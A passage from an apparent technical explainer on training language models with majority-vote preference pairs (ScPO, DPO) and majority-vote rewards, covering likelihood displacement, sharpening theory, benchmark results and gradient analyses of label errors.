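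Shared parameters can also create exceptions to the rule that probabilistic labels never reorder responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ, which sets their logits to θ, −θ and 0, so raising the first response's logit lowers the second's. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the responses probabilities of 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the best response is the most likely. With fifty comparisons between the first and third and five for each other pair, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best response is now the least likely, because the many comparisons that favor the first response over the third pushed θ up. Real models have billions of parameters, but the example shows that how often each pair is compared can matter as much as which response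 wins.

Wills and colleagues identify a separate limit, which more parameters can't remove. The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO predicts preferences from differences between scores, and for any three responses a, b and c, the differences a − b, b − c and c − a must sum to zero. The labels in the table model satisfy this condition, since log(p_a/p_b), log(p_b/p_c) and log(p_c/p_a) cancel. But suppose the more frequent answer wins 90% of comparisons regardless of the size of its lead. The log-odds are then 2.2 for a over b, b over c and a over c, and no set of scores can reproduce all three, even though the ranking is consistent. ScPO avoids this problem by building only one pair per question, but a method that compares many answers to the same question may not.

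### Why the chosen response can lose probability

In the table, a gradient step always makes the chosen answer more likely, but in a language model the chosen response often becomes less likely. The loss allows this because the margin is log 4 both when the chosen response's probability halves and the rejected one's falls to an eighth of its value, and when the chosen one's doubles and the rejected one's halves.

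Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it *likelihood displacement* when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. It happened even when they trained on a single prompt, to which the model replies with one word indicating whether it agrees with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of it went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

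The cause lies in how a model computes its logits. It represents the text so far as a vector h and each possible next token z as a vector W_z, and the logit of z is the inner product of the two. For a pair of single tokens, DPO moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's, which changes every token's logit according to how well its vector aligns with that direction. In an invented one-dimensional example, the vectors are 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", so the number measures negation. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is 1 − 2 = −1, and a step of length one changes the logits by −1, −2 and +1. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but only because the model has moved away from negation. Probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 would become 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46.

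Razin and colleagues prove that, for single tokens, the chosen one loses more probability the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected one's. For longer responses they derive a similarity score, CHES. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the h vectors along the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \lVert S^+\rVert^2.$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the groups with higher scores lost more probability, and those with the lowest scores gained probability. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, didn't predict the effect.

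Two attempts at the same word problem tend to be similar, so displacement is a plausible risk for majority pairs. Pang and colleagues observed it on GSM8K with pairs from gold labels. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less likely over training, especially if the model had first been fine-tuned on them. In *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the probability of the chosen responses stopped rising late in training while that of the rejected ones fell sharply, and the paper argues that a relative loss is therefore unsuitable for reasoning. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the logarithm magnifies changes in small probabilities, so the rejected response can come to dominate training. This could affect ScPO, because its rejected responses are rare by design.

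For accuracy, where the lost probability goes matters more than the drop itself. If it goes to other solutions with the same final answer, accuracy doesn't suffer. An experiment on refusals gives little support for the hope that displacement favors the correct answer when both responses in a pair are wrong. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs sampled from the model, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, but the refusal rate also fell when they trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a small model trained on dialogue, the probability moved to outputs that the model already gave with high confidence. If mathematical solutions behave the same way, displacement would add to sharpening.

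ScPO counters displacement with the extra term it takes from Pang and colleagues. For a chosen response of |y⁺| tokens and a vote weight w, the term is

$$-\frac{\alpha\, w}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x), \qquad \alpha = 1.$$

The likelihood term directly rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely, whether that response is correct or wrong. It is weak at the start of a round, when its coefficient for a 100-token solution is 0.01w, compared with 0.25w for the DPO part. The DPO coefficient shrinks as the margin grows, and the two are equal at a margin of about 7.8. Beyond that point the likelihood term is stronger, so it acts mainly as a brake late in training.

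The evidence that the term helps is mixed. Pang and colleagues found that it made a large difference on GSM8K, but Razin and colleagues found that it merely prevented the fall in refusals, while training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), adding the term lowered accuracy even though it kept the chosen responses more likely. Their average log-probability during the third round was −126 with the term and −166 without it.

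### Rankings that training leaves unchanged

Chen and colleagues tested whether preference training teaches a model to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They call the share of pairs for which it does so *ranking accuracy*. Widely used preference-trained models scored below 60% on common datasets of human and AI preferences. Chen and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

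The reason is that the loss measures change relative to the reference model. Let c be the logarithm of how many times more likely the rejected response is under the reference model. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the margin reaches c, which means that the loss must fall to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

If β = 0.5 and the rejected response starts out ten times as likely as the chosen one, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.27 before the two are equally likely. But the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so a ratio of e²⁰ between two responses is not unusual. With that ratio, the loss would have to fall below 0.00005.

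How much of a failure this is depends on what one expects from DPO. Wills and colleagues argue that the natural measure of its success is whether training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the reference model. For hard labels, their bound implies that if the average loss is L, the share of pairs that moved in the wrong direction is at most √(2L). A loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees that at least 80% moved in the right direction, but the rejected response may still be more likely than the chosen one, and both may have become less likely. Chen and colleagues don't treat ranking accuracy as a measure of quality either. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's text rose together early in training, but later the text got worse while ranking accuracy kept rising. Some of the uncorrected pairs may also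 have had bad labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that a reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of five open preference datasets.

None of these experiments used majority-vote labels. Human preferences often contradict the model's own ranking, whereas a majority label usually agrees with it, at least at the level of final answers. (It can still disagree with the model's ranking of individual responses, since a long correct solution can be less likely than a short wrong one.) If DPO mainly widens existing differences, it should learn majority labels more easily than most other labels. It should also be slow to learn a reversed pair that came from an unlucky sample, because doing so requires overturning the model's ranking. A wrong population majority doesn't present this obstacle, because the label favors the answer the model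 already gives most often.

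## When accuracy rises towards that of the majority vote

A majority vote usually beats a single response, but it needs many responses to every question. Training on majority answers is meant to get the same benefit from one response. In the table model, sharpening moves probability towards each question's most frequent answer, so single-sample accuracy moves towards majority accuracy. This is an improvement only if majority accuracy is higher.

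### The condition for improvement

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. It gives the correct answer with probability 0.55 on 60 of them and 0.45 on the other 40, so its single-sample accuracy is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 51%. Full sharpening turns every 0.55 into 1 and every 0.45 into 0, which raises accuracy to 60%. If 40 questions are at 0.55 and 60 are at 0.45, accuracy instead falls from 49% to 40%.

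Even in the first case, accuracy on the 40 questions where the majority answer is wrong falls from 45% to zero. Before training, five attempts at one of these questions would include a correct answer 95% of the time, but after full sharpening every attempt would be wrong.

In general, let p_i be the probability of the correct answer to question i, and let c_i be 1 if the population majority is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Over N questions, full sharpening changes average accuracy by

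$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - p_i).$$

Accuracy therefore rises exactly when majority accuracy, measured with unlimited votes, exceeds single-sample accuracy.

The condition can hold even when most majority answers are wrong. If the model that Liao and colleagues tested on AIME 2024 always gave its majority answer to each question, its accuracy would rise by 11.5 points, although four in five of those answers are wrong. It would lose little accuracy on the questions with wrong majority answers because it rarely solved them anyway. A model loses more accuracy on questions that it often answers correctly but for which it gives one particular wrong answer slightly more often.

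In practice, training does not fully sharpen the model's answer distribution. With probabilistic labels and β = 0.5, the table model raises a probability of 0.55 to 0.65 and lowers one of 0.45 to 0.35, so accuracy in the first example rises only from 51% to 53%. Voting over few responses also limits the gain. A vote over nine responses would be right on 52% of these questions and a vote over 101 on 57%, so a model that learned the nine-vote labels perfectly would gain little more than one percentage point.

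### The theory of sharpening

Training a model on its own outputs cannot add information that the model lacks, but *Self-Improvement in Language Models* offers an explanation of why it can still help. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is intractable in the worst case. The model therefore has information that may take a lot of computation to extract, and training can do the search in advance and store the result in the model.

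The formal theory takes the log-probability of a whole response as the reward. It calls a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, the model gives the original model's likeliest response a probability of at least 1 − δ. How hard this is to achieve depends on a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where π_base is the original model and y*(x) its likeliest response to question x. A response with a probability of one in a thousand takes a thousand draws on average to appear, so C is the average number of draws needed to see the likeliest response once. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and computes their probabilities needs a total number of samples at least proportional to C. (A version of DPO that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this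 dependence, under further assumptions about the model. ScPO doesn't explore in this way.)

Coverage is a much weaker requirement for final answers than for full solutions. A particular solution may have a probability far below one in a million, while its final answer has a vote share of 0.3 and appears in about one in three draws. However, the developer must also identify it as the most frequent answer, which takes more draws when its lead is small. The theory's guarantee for its DPO-style method similarly requires the most likely response to be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other, and the amount of data in the guarantee grows with 1/γ². If the same rule held for final answers, a split of 0.51 to 0.49 would require about 30 times as much data as a split of 0.55 to 0.45.

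These guarantees concern reaching the most likely response, which may be wrong. The paper tests whether likely responses are also good ones on several small models. Drawing 50 responses and keeping the most likely one often gave better accuracy than greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. Majority voting generally improved accuracy more. Selecting by likelihood sometimes reduced accuracy as the number of samples grew, either because the model was weak at the task or because its most likely responses were short and skipped the reasoning.

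Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the most likely of 50 responses raised its accuracy by about 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to greedy decoding by the original model. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Training can thus build at least some of the benefit of searching over samples into the model, although this experiment used neither preference pairs nor votes.

The ScPO results mostly use greedy decoding, which also affects how to interpret them. If the model wrote its answer immediately, greedy decoding would already return the majority answer, and sharpening could add nothing. When the model reasons first, the greedy answer and the majority answer can differ. Suppose that in the restaurant example, 40% of the model's responses begin by dropping the appetizer and reach 96, while 30% begin with the appetizer and 30% with the entrees, and both of these groups reach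 108. Greedy decoding follows the most probable route and answers 96, although 60% of the votes go to 108. Training on the vote can correct this by making one of the sound routes more probable than the faulty one.

### ScPO on Llama-3 8B

Prasad and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-3 8B because Meta may have trained the instruction-tuned version on the gold answers of GSM8K and MATH. They compared two rounds of ScPO with three alternatives: preference pairs from gold labels, fine-tuning on majority answers, and preference pairs ordered by the reward model ArmoRM. The table gives percent accuracy after the first and second rounds.

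| Training signal | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 8 | MATH, greedy | MATH, vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 41.17 | 51.80 | 14.46 | 18.20 |
| Reward-model pairs | 48.67 / 50.11 | 69.98 / 61.25 | 18.06 / 18.08 | 24.20 / 22.64 |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 53.53 / 56.71 | 63.91 / 62.55 | 16.78 / 16.96 | 22.92 / 20.20 |
| ScPO | 61.03 / 63.91 | 71.49 / 71.11 | 17.36 / 19.72 | 25.70 / 24.58 |
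| Gold pairs | 61.41 / 64.29 | 72.93 / 72.56 | 18.64 / 20.32 | 26.88 / 26.88 |

On GSM8K, greedy accuracy rose by 19.9 points in the first round of ScPO and 2.9 in the second. The paper's text mistakenly gives the two-round total of 22.74 points as the gain from a single round. ScPO achieved 98% of the improvement from training on gold pairs on GSM8K and 90% on MATH. The GSM8K test has about 1,300 questions, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. The 0.4-point gap between ScPO and training on gold pairs could easily be due to chance, but the results also don't rule out a real disadvantage of a point or two for ScPO.

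The comparison with reward-model pairs is less controlled. ScPO used a vote threshold, a vote weight and extra machine-written problems, and the reward-model runs used none of these. On MATH, reward-model pairs gave slightly higher accuracy after one round.

Fine-tuning on majority answers is a closer comparison for ScPO because both use the same vote-based filtering and add machine-written problems. ScPO beat it by 7.2 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH after two rounds, and Prasad and colleagues credit the weighted preference objective. Their ablation suggests the weight contributes only a small part of this. With every weight set to 1, ScPO reached 62.62% on GSM8K and 18.74% on MATH in the second round, so the weight added 1.3 and 1.0 points. Most of the advantage over fine-tuning presumably comes from training against a rejected response.

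ZebraLogic is a harder test of voting because the answer is an entire grid that assigns names, drinks and other attributes to houses. Prasad and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B and drew 16 responses per puzzle. In the first round they accepted a majority grid with as few as two votes, since two complete grids seldom match by accident. Puzzle accuracy rose from 11.6% to 17.0% after one round and 18.1% after two, compared with 16.8% for two rounds of fine-tuning on majority grids and 11.3% for one round with reward-model pairs. ScPO's gain came mainly from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%, while accuracy on hard ones rose from 0.4% to 2.5%. The share of individual cells that the model filled in correctly rose to 47.6% and then fell to 45.2% in the second round, even though the model solved more puzzles in that round.

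### Majority accuracy after the first round

In the second round of ScPO on GSM8K and MATH, greedy accuracy kept rising while majority accuracy stopped rising. The gap between them shrank from 10.5 points to 7.2 on GSM8K and from 8.3 to 4.9 on MATH. A third round changed little. Greedy accuracy reached 64.21% on GSM8K and 19.76% on MATH, and majority accuracy was 70.81% and 24.66%. Prasad and colleagues also found that the vote share of the most frequent answer grew with each round, and they suggest that voting helps less once a model answers more consistently. This is what we would expect from sharpening, since a fully sharpened model would give the same answer every time and voting could not improve its accuracy.

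Majority accuracy does not always level off. When Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1 8B, it rose in both rounds, from 59.59% to 71.95% and then 75.13% on GSM8K, and from 24.62% to 27.74% and then 30.10% on MATH. Greedy accuracy after two rounds was 64.22% on GSM8K and 23.20% on MATH, the latter slightly above the 22.86% from gold pairs.

### Labels outside the preference pairs

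ScPO's preference pairs used no gold labels in these runs, but the 800 or so labeled development questions still influenced the results. On GSM8K and MATH, Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best checkpoint of each round, which also set the number of passes over the data. A developer with no labels couldn't do this. If accuracy rises early and then collapses, this selection keeps a checkpoint from before the collapse. The reported figures therefore show what majority pairs can achieve with the help of a small labeled set, which takes much less work to produce than labels for every training question.

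ZebraLogic has no training or development set. Prasad and colleagues took the number of passes from their MATH runs, so their method still relied indirectly on labels. They trained on the thousand test puzzles, without solutions, and on machine-written variations of them. This is fair if the aim is to solve a known set of puzzles, but it doesn't show that the model would do better on new ones.

A variant of the third round on GSM8K gives some idea of how much training on test questions helps. Greedy accuracy was 65.35% with pairs built from the test questions and 64.21% with pairs built from the training questions. On MATH, the figures were 20.00% and 19.76%. Both differences are within sampling error. But these models had already been trained for two rounds on similar questions, so the effect could be larger on ZebraLogic, where every round used the test puzzles.

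### Gains beyond the seed model's vote

After two rounds of training, the ScPO model answered 63.91% of GSM8K questions correctly with a single greedy response. The seed model scored 51.80% with a majority vote over eight responses, though an appendix to the paper gives 58.80% for what should be the same measurement. If training only moved probability towards the seed model's most frequent answers, the trained model's accuracy could not exceed that of the seed model's population majority.

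An eight-sample vote understates the accuracy of the population majority, as the 100-question example showed. This could explain part of the excess, but something else probably improved as well. The trained model's own eight-sample vote reached 71%, so for the understatement to explain all of the excess, the seed model's population majority would have to be right about 20 points more often than its eight-sample vote.

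One possible cause is better answer formatting, although this is a conjecture. The GSM8K prompt includes an instruction to put the final number on a new line after four hash signs, and the test requires an exact match. A base model hasn't been trained to follow such instructions. A model that solves 62% of the problems but leaves a third of its answers unreadable to the program would score only 41%. Responses with a majority answer are readable by construction, so training on them would teach the format along with the mathematics. The large gains from fine-tuning and reward-model pairs fit this explanation, since both also raised majority accuracy on GSM8K well above the seed model's.

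*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) reports that its method of reinforcement learning without labels worked directly on Qwen2.5 base models, which gave consistent answers from the start, but not on Llama-3 base models. It did work on an instruction-tuned Llama. The paper suggests that Qwen2.5 could already follow instructions because it saw question-and-answer pairs in pretraining. This makes poor formatting by the Llama-3 base model a more plausible explanation for the rise in accuracy, but counting the seed model's unreadable answers before and after training would test it directly. The other main explanation is that training on one question improves reasoning on others, because the model uses the same parameters for all questions.

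### Later experiments on other models

Instruction-tuned models can already present an answer, so the effect of sharpening is easier to see in them. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) re-implemented ScPO on two such models as a baseline for their own method. The benchmarks included ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

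| Model and benchmark | Greedy, before | Greedy, after | Untrained vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.2 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 84.5 | 86.0 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPQA | 32.4 | 33.7 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, hardest MATH level | 22.6 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 90.0 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 89.1 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
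| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 30.6 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hardest MATH level | 45.4 | 49.6 | 54.6 |

Training raised accuracy in all eight cases, but only by one to four points. In seven of them, the trained model's greedy accuracy stayed below the untrained model's vote, as expected from sharpening. The exception is Qwen on GPQA, where the test set contains the questions used for training. In the other seven cases, training closed between about a quarter and four fifths of the gap to the vote, depending on the benchmark. The gain therefore depends heavily on how much better the vote was before training, and modern models have little room to improve on GSM8K.

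Jang and colleagues also found that responses with a popular and correct final answer often contain faulty reasoning. Their method adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to the score. It did better than their version of ScPO on most of these benchmarks, usually by about a point, but not on the hardest MATH questions.

In their 2026 study of majority labels, Wang and colleagues used an online form of DPO, which draws new responses and builds new pairs throughout training. They trained on the test questions, but they didn't use the correct answers to pick the best checkpoint and instead reported the final one. With plain vote counts as labels, the average accuracy of 32 responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 34.3% to 44.6% on AMC and from 63.5% to 71.4% on MATH-500. These runs also used reweighting and a cache of earlier answers, so the gains can't be attributed to the votes alone.

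Wang and colleagues also tracked which problems the models solved. With their full method, which chooses the winning answer by a score instead of a count, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovered about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its initial vote had solved, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct recovered nearly all of them. Both also solved some problems that the vote had got wrong, so the initial vote predicted final accuracy well but was not a strict ceiling. On AIME 2025, two of the five models they tested collapsed.

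*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. Three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again. DPO then trains the model to prefer responses with the majority answer over the rest. When a Llama model with eight billion parameters answered alone, its accuracy rose from 57.9% to 77.4% on GSM8K and from 22.9% to 46.0% on MATH after training. On both benchmarks, the trained model alone was more accurate than three untrained copies that debated and voted.

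The set-up may explain part of the improvement. Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and compressed the models to four-bit precision. A model that learns to finish within the limit would gain accuracy without reasoning better. They report that the improvements persist in tests without the limit or the compression, so this can't be the whole explanation. The results vary a lot between models. Phi-4B, a small Microsoft model, improved from 67.3% to 76.9% on GSM8K, stayed at 34.6% on MATH and lost a point on MathQA, another set of mathematics questions. Fine-tuning on the majority responses did worse than DPO in most cases, and it cut the eight-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.9% to 42.1%.

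*NaturalReasoning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Fine-tuning on self-consistent responses gave an average accuracy of 41.9%, and DPO with self-consistency gave 39.7%, although both improved on the instruction-tuned starting model. When a large reward model was used instead of votes to choose the responses, the averages were almost the same, at 42.0% for fine-tuning and 39.7% for DPO. DPO's lower accuracy therefore seems to come from DPO itself in this set-up, not from the votes. ScPO's lead over fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH may also not carry over to other tasks.

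Majority labels have also been useful in other training methods. In *Better, Faster* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on majority pseudo-labels gave an average gain of 6.14%, slightly less than with gold answers. However, the choice of training questions can matter more than the choice of model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on majority votes with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger and newer model than those in the preference experiments above. Performance was stable when the training questions came from MATH and mixed when they came from past AIME exams, but it collapsed when they came from DAPO, another collection of mathematics problems. The earlier Qwen2.5-Math-7B had shown much the same pattern.

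## How training on other questions can correct a wrong majority

Sharpening a model's answers to a single question can't replace a wrong majority with the correct answer. Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting it generally takes outside supervision, yet some of their models learned to solve problems that the initial vote had got wrong. Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns from many questions at once, and what it learns from the others can outweigh a wrong label on one. Their measurements are of GRPO, so applying them to preference pairs requires further argument.

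### One update from many questions

GRPO sums the weighted gradients of the responses to every question in a batch and uses the total to update the model's parameters once. The model uses these same parameters to answer every question.

Suppose the restaurant question gets the wrong label of 96. The gradient from that question makes the model more likely to leave out the appetizer. But if the batch contains fifty shopping and travel problems on which the majority correctly counts every item, their gradients make the model more likely to count every item, and this can carry over to the restaurant bill.

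Wilson and colleagues measured how much a question's own gradient affects the model's output on that question. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along the question's own gradient changed that output less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, the question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change.

The updates from other questions also have to raise correctness on the mislabeled question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority. According to a first-order approximation, the update from majority labels still raised the expected correctness on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between this update and the gradient that each question would have had under its gold label. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.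 The other questions contributed 0.075 to this cosine, compared with 0.074 when those questions had gold labels. The mislabeled question itself contributed 0.007. These values are small, as expected when most of a question's gradient is specific to that question, but the wrong labels elsewhere in the batch had almost no effect on the other questions' contribution.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

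Let G_gold be the batch update with gold labels and G_mv the update with majority labels on the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the second into a part along the first and a part perpendicular to it:

$$G_{\mathrm{mv}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\mathrm{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The *shrinkage* λ is the fraction of the gold update that training on majority labels leaves out. It acts roughly like a lower learning rate. The perpendicular part E⊥ is the *misdirection*, which moves the model in a direction the gold labels would not.

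Misdirection depends on how the errors of different questions add up. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of their number, as the distance covered in a random walk does. If they share a direction, the sum eventually grows in proportion to their number, and so does the gold signal. Let N be the number of questions in the batch and ε the fraction with a wrong majority. Let s_g be the typical length of one question's gold gradient, and s_e the typical length of the perpendicular error on a mislabeled question. Finally, let ρ_g and ρ_e be the average alignment between different questions' gold gradients and between their errors. The length R of the misdirection relative to the gold update is then given by

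$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon N-1)\rho_e}{1+(N-1)\rho_g}.$$

If ρ_e is zero, R falls towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If ρ_e is positive, R approaches a floor of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

and no batch size removes it. The table shows R for an invented case in which 30% of labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients are equally long, and ρ_g is 0.02.

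| Questions in the batch | Errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as the gold gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The formula follows from expanding the squared length of a sum of vectors, but it is not yet known whether the errors of real majority labels share a direction. They would if, for example, a model always calculated percentages from the wrong base. The majority answers to questions about tips, discounts and interest would then all be wrong for the same reason, and training on a batch of them would reinforce the mistake.

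### Comparing the gradients

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sampled response. Changing the reward only changes the weight on each gradient, so they could compute the update under any reward from the same responses. They did this for three Qwen models and two Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The raw cosine between two updates is hard to interpret, because even two gold updates from different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and computed three cosines across the halves: X between the majority and gold updates, Y between the two gold updates, and Z between the two majority updates. The ratio X/√(YZ) estimates what the cosine between majority and gold updates would be with unlimited questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base it is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1. The estimates for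 the five models range from 0.997 to 1.013 (sampling error can push them above 1).

A cosine near 1 can still correspond to a noticeable angle. The lower end of the 95% interval is 0.988 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which allows a deviation of 9 degrees, and 0.921 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which allows 23 degrees. The data therefore show no systematic deviation, but they don't rule out a modest one that could matter over many updates.

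The comparison also leaves out some of the hardest questions, because the main analysis of Qwen3-4B-Base uses only the 164 of 256 questions with both correct and wrong responses. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, the gold reward gives no gradient, but the majority reward still reinforces the most common wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 questions, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the length of the gold update. The additional errors were therefore large but showed no clear common direction.

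### Error rate and error structure

To separate the effect of how many labels are wrong from the effect of which ones are wrong, Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold labels in two ways. First, they flipped each 0-or-1 reward independently with probability ε. A reward r then has an expected value of (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε, so the expected update is the gold update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Random flips therefore shrink the expected update but don't systematically misdirect it. Second, they flipped the same fraction of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses correct.

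| Reward (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) | Responses scored differently from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold with flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold with flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random vote | 18.9% | 0.961 |

At an error rate of 20%, random flips left the update's direction intact, while flips based on length turned it by more than 70 degrees. At 31%, flips based on length left the update pointing slightly away from the gold direction.

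The *random vote* in the last row takes the answer of one randomly chosen response as the label, so it rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency. It has fewer errors than the 20% random flips but a lower cosine. Wilson and colleagues attribute the lower cosine to a preference for frequent answers that is present on every question, so the errors add up. The majority-vote reward matches the gold reward wherever the majority is correct, and its errors elsewhere seem specific to each question. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on those with a wrong one. The alignment between majority-vote errors was below 0.0005 in both groups, about the same as for a random-noise reward.

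### Repaired majorities and the remaining gap

If this account is right, training on some questions should correct wrong majorities on others. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards on DeepScaleR, a set of 29,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. With 64 responses per problem, the untrained model had a wrong majority on 66 of the 134. After 20 updates, 13 of those 66 (about 20%) had a correct majority. Resampling the same model changed a wrong majority into a correct one only 7% of the time. Of the 68 problems with a correct majority before training, three lost it, fewer than expected from resampling alone. The numbers are small (the 95% interval for the correction rate runs from 11% to 29%), but they are difficult to explain if the votes on each question affect only the model's answers to that question.

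Gold labels still gave better results. On all of MATH-500, majority accuracy over 64 responses rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority-vote rewards and to 0.845 with gold rewards. Single-sample accuracy rose by 24 points with majority votes and 26 with gold labels. Training on votes achieved about 90% of the gold-label improvement in single-sample accuracy but only about a quarter of the improvement in majority accuracy. The model's gains from its own votes came mostly from sharpening and less from correcting wrong majorities.

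Updates that almost agree at each step can evidently lead to different models. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of successive updates were nearly perpendicular over nine consecutive steps, with an average cosine of 0.03. The sum of these errors still grew slightly faster than a random walk, with an exponent of 0.59, compared with 0.54 when they randomised the signs of the errors. The gold signal grew faster, with an exponent of 0.76. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, so errors that average out within a batch are probably not its main cause.

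The age of the labels also matters. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's majority answers with the untrained model's. The two sets of labels were about equally accurate, with the old ones correct on 33% of questions and the current ones on 35%, but the old labels produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current ones.

All the training results come from one model and runs of 26 steps, with only two runs per reward. The gradient comparison also ignores the optimizer, Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient and can change the direction of an update. Wilson and colleagues present error coherence as a criterion for when majority labels can replace gold ones. They expect majority labels to fail when many questions share a misconception, or when a model is trained repeatedly on the same questions until the errors accumulate.

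### Gains beyond the initial majority in TTRL

*TTRL*, which applies reinforcement learning to unlabeled test questions, reported earlier signs of the same effect. On MATH-500, the majority answer among 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct 66.4% of the time before training. After training, a single response was correct about 83% of the time. Zuo and colleagues also report that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC raised its average accuracy more than 20 points above its initial majority accuracy. Training the 7B model on one benchmark also raised its accuracy on the others, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

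Zuo and colleagues explain the gains partly by what they call a "lucky hit". When the majority label is wrong, any wrong answer that differs from it still correctly gets a reward of zero. Early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers varied widely.

That second figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose that out of 16 responses, three share a wrong answer, one is correct and twelve give other wrong answers. The majority reward agrees with the answer key on twelve of the 16, or 75%. But it reinforces only the three responses that share a wrong answer, and it makes the correct response less likely along with the rest. The study by Wilson and colleagues, which used corrupted labels, shows more directly that the fraction of correct rewards is a poor guide to the direction of an update.

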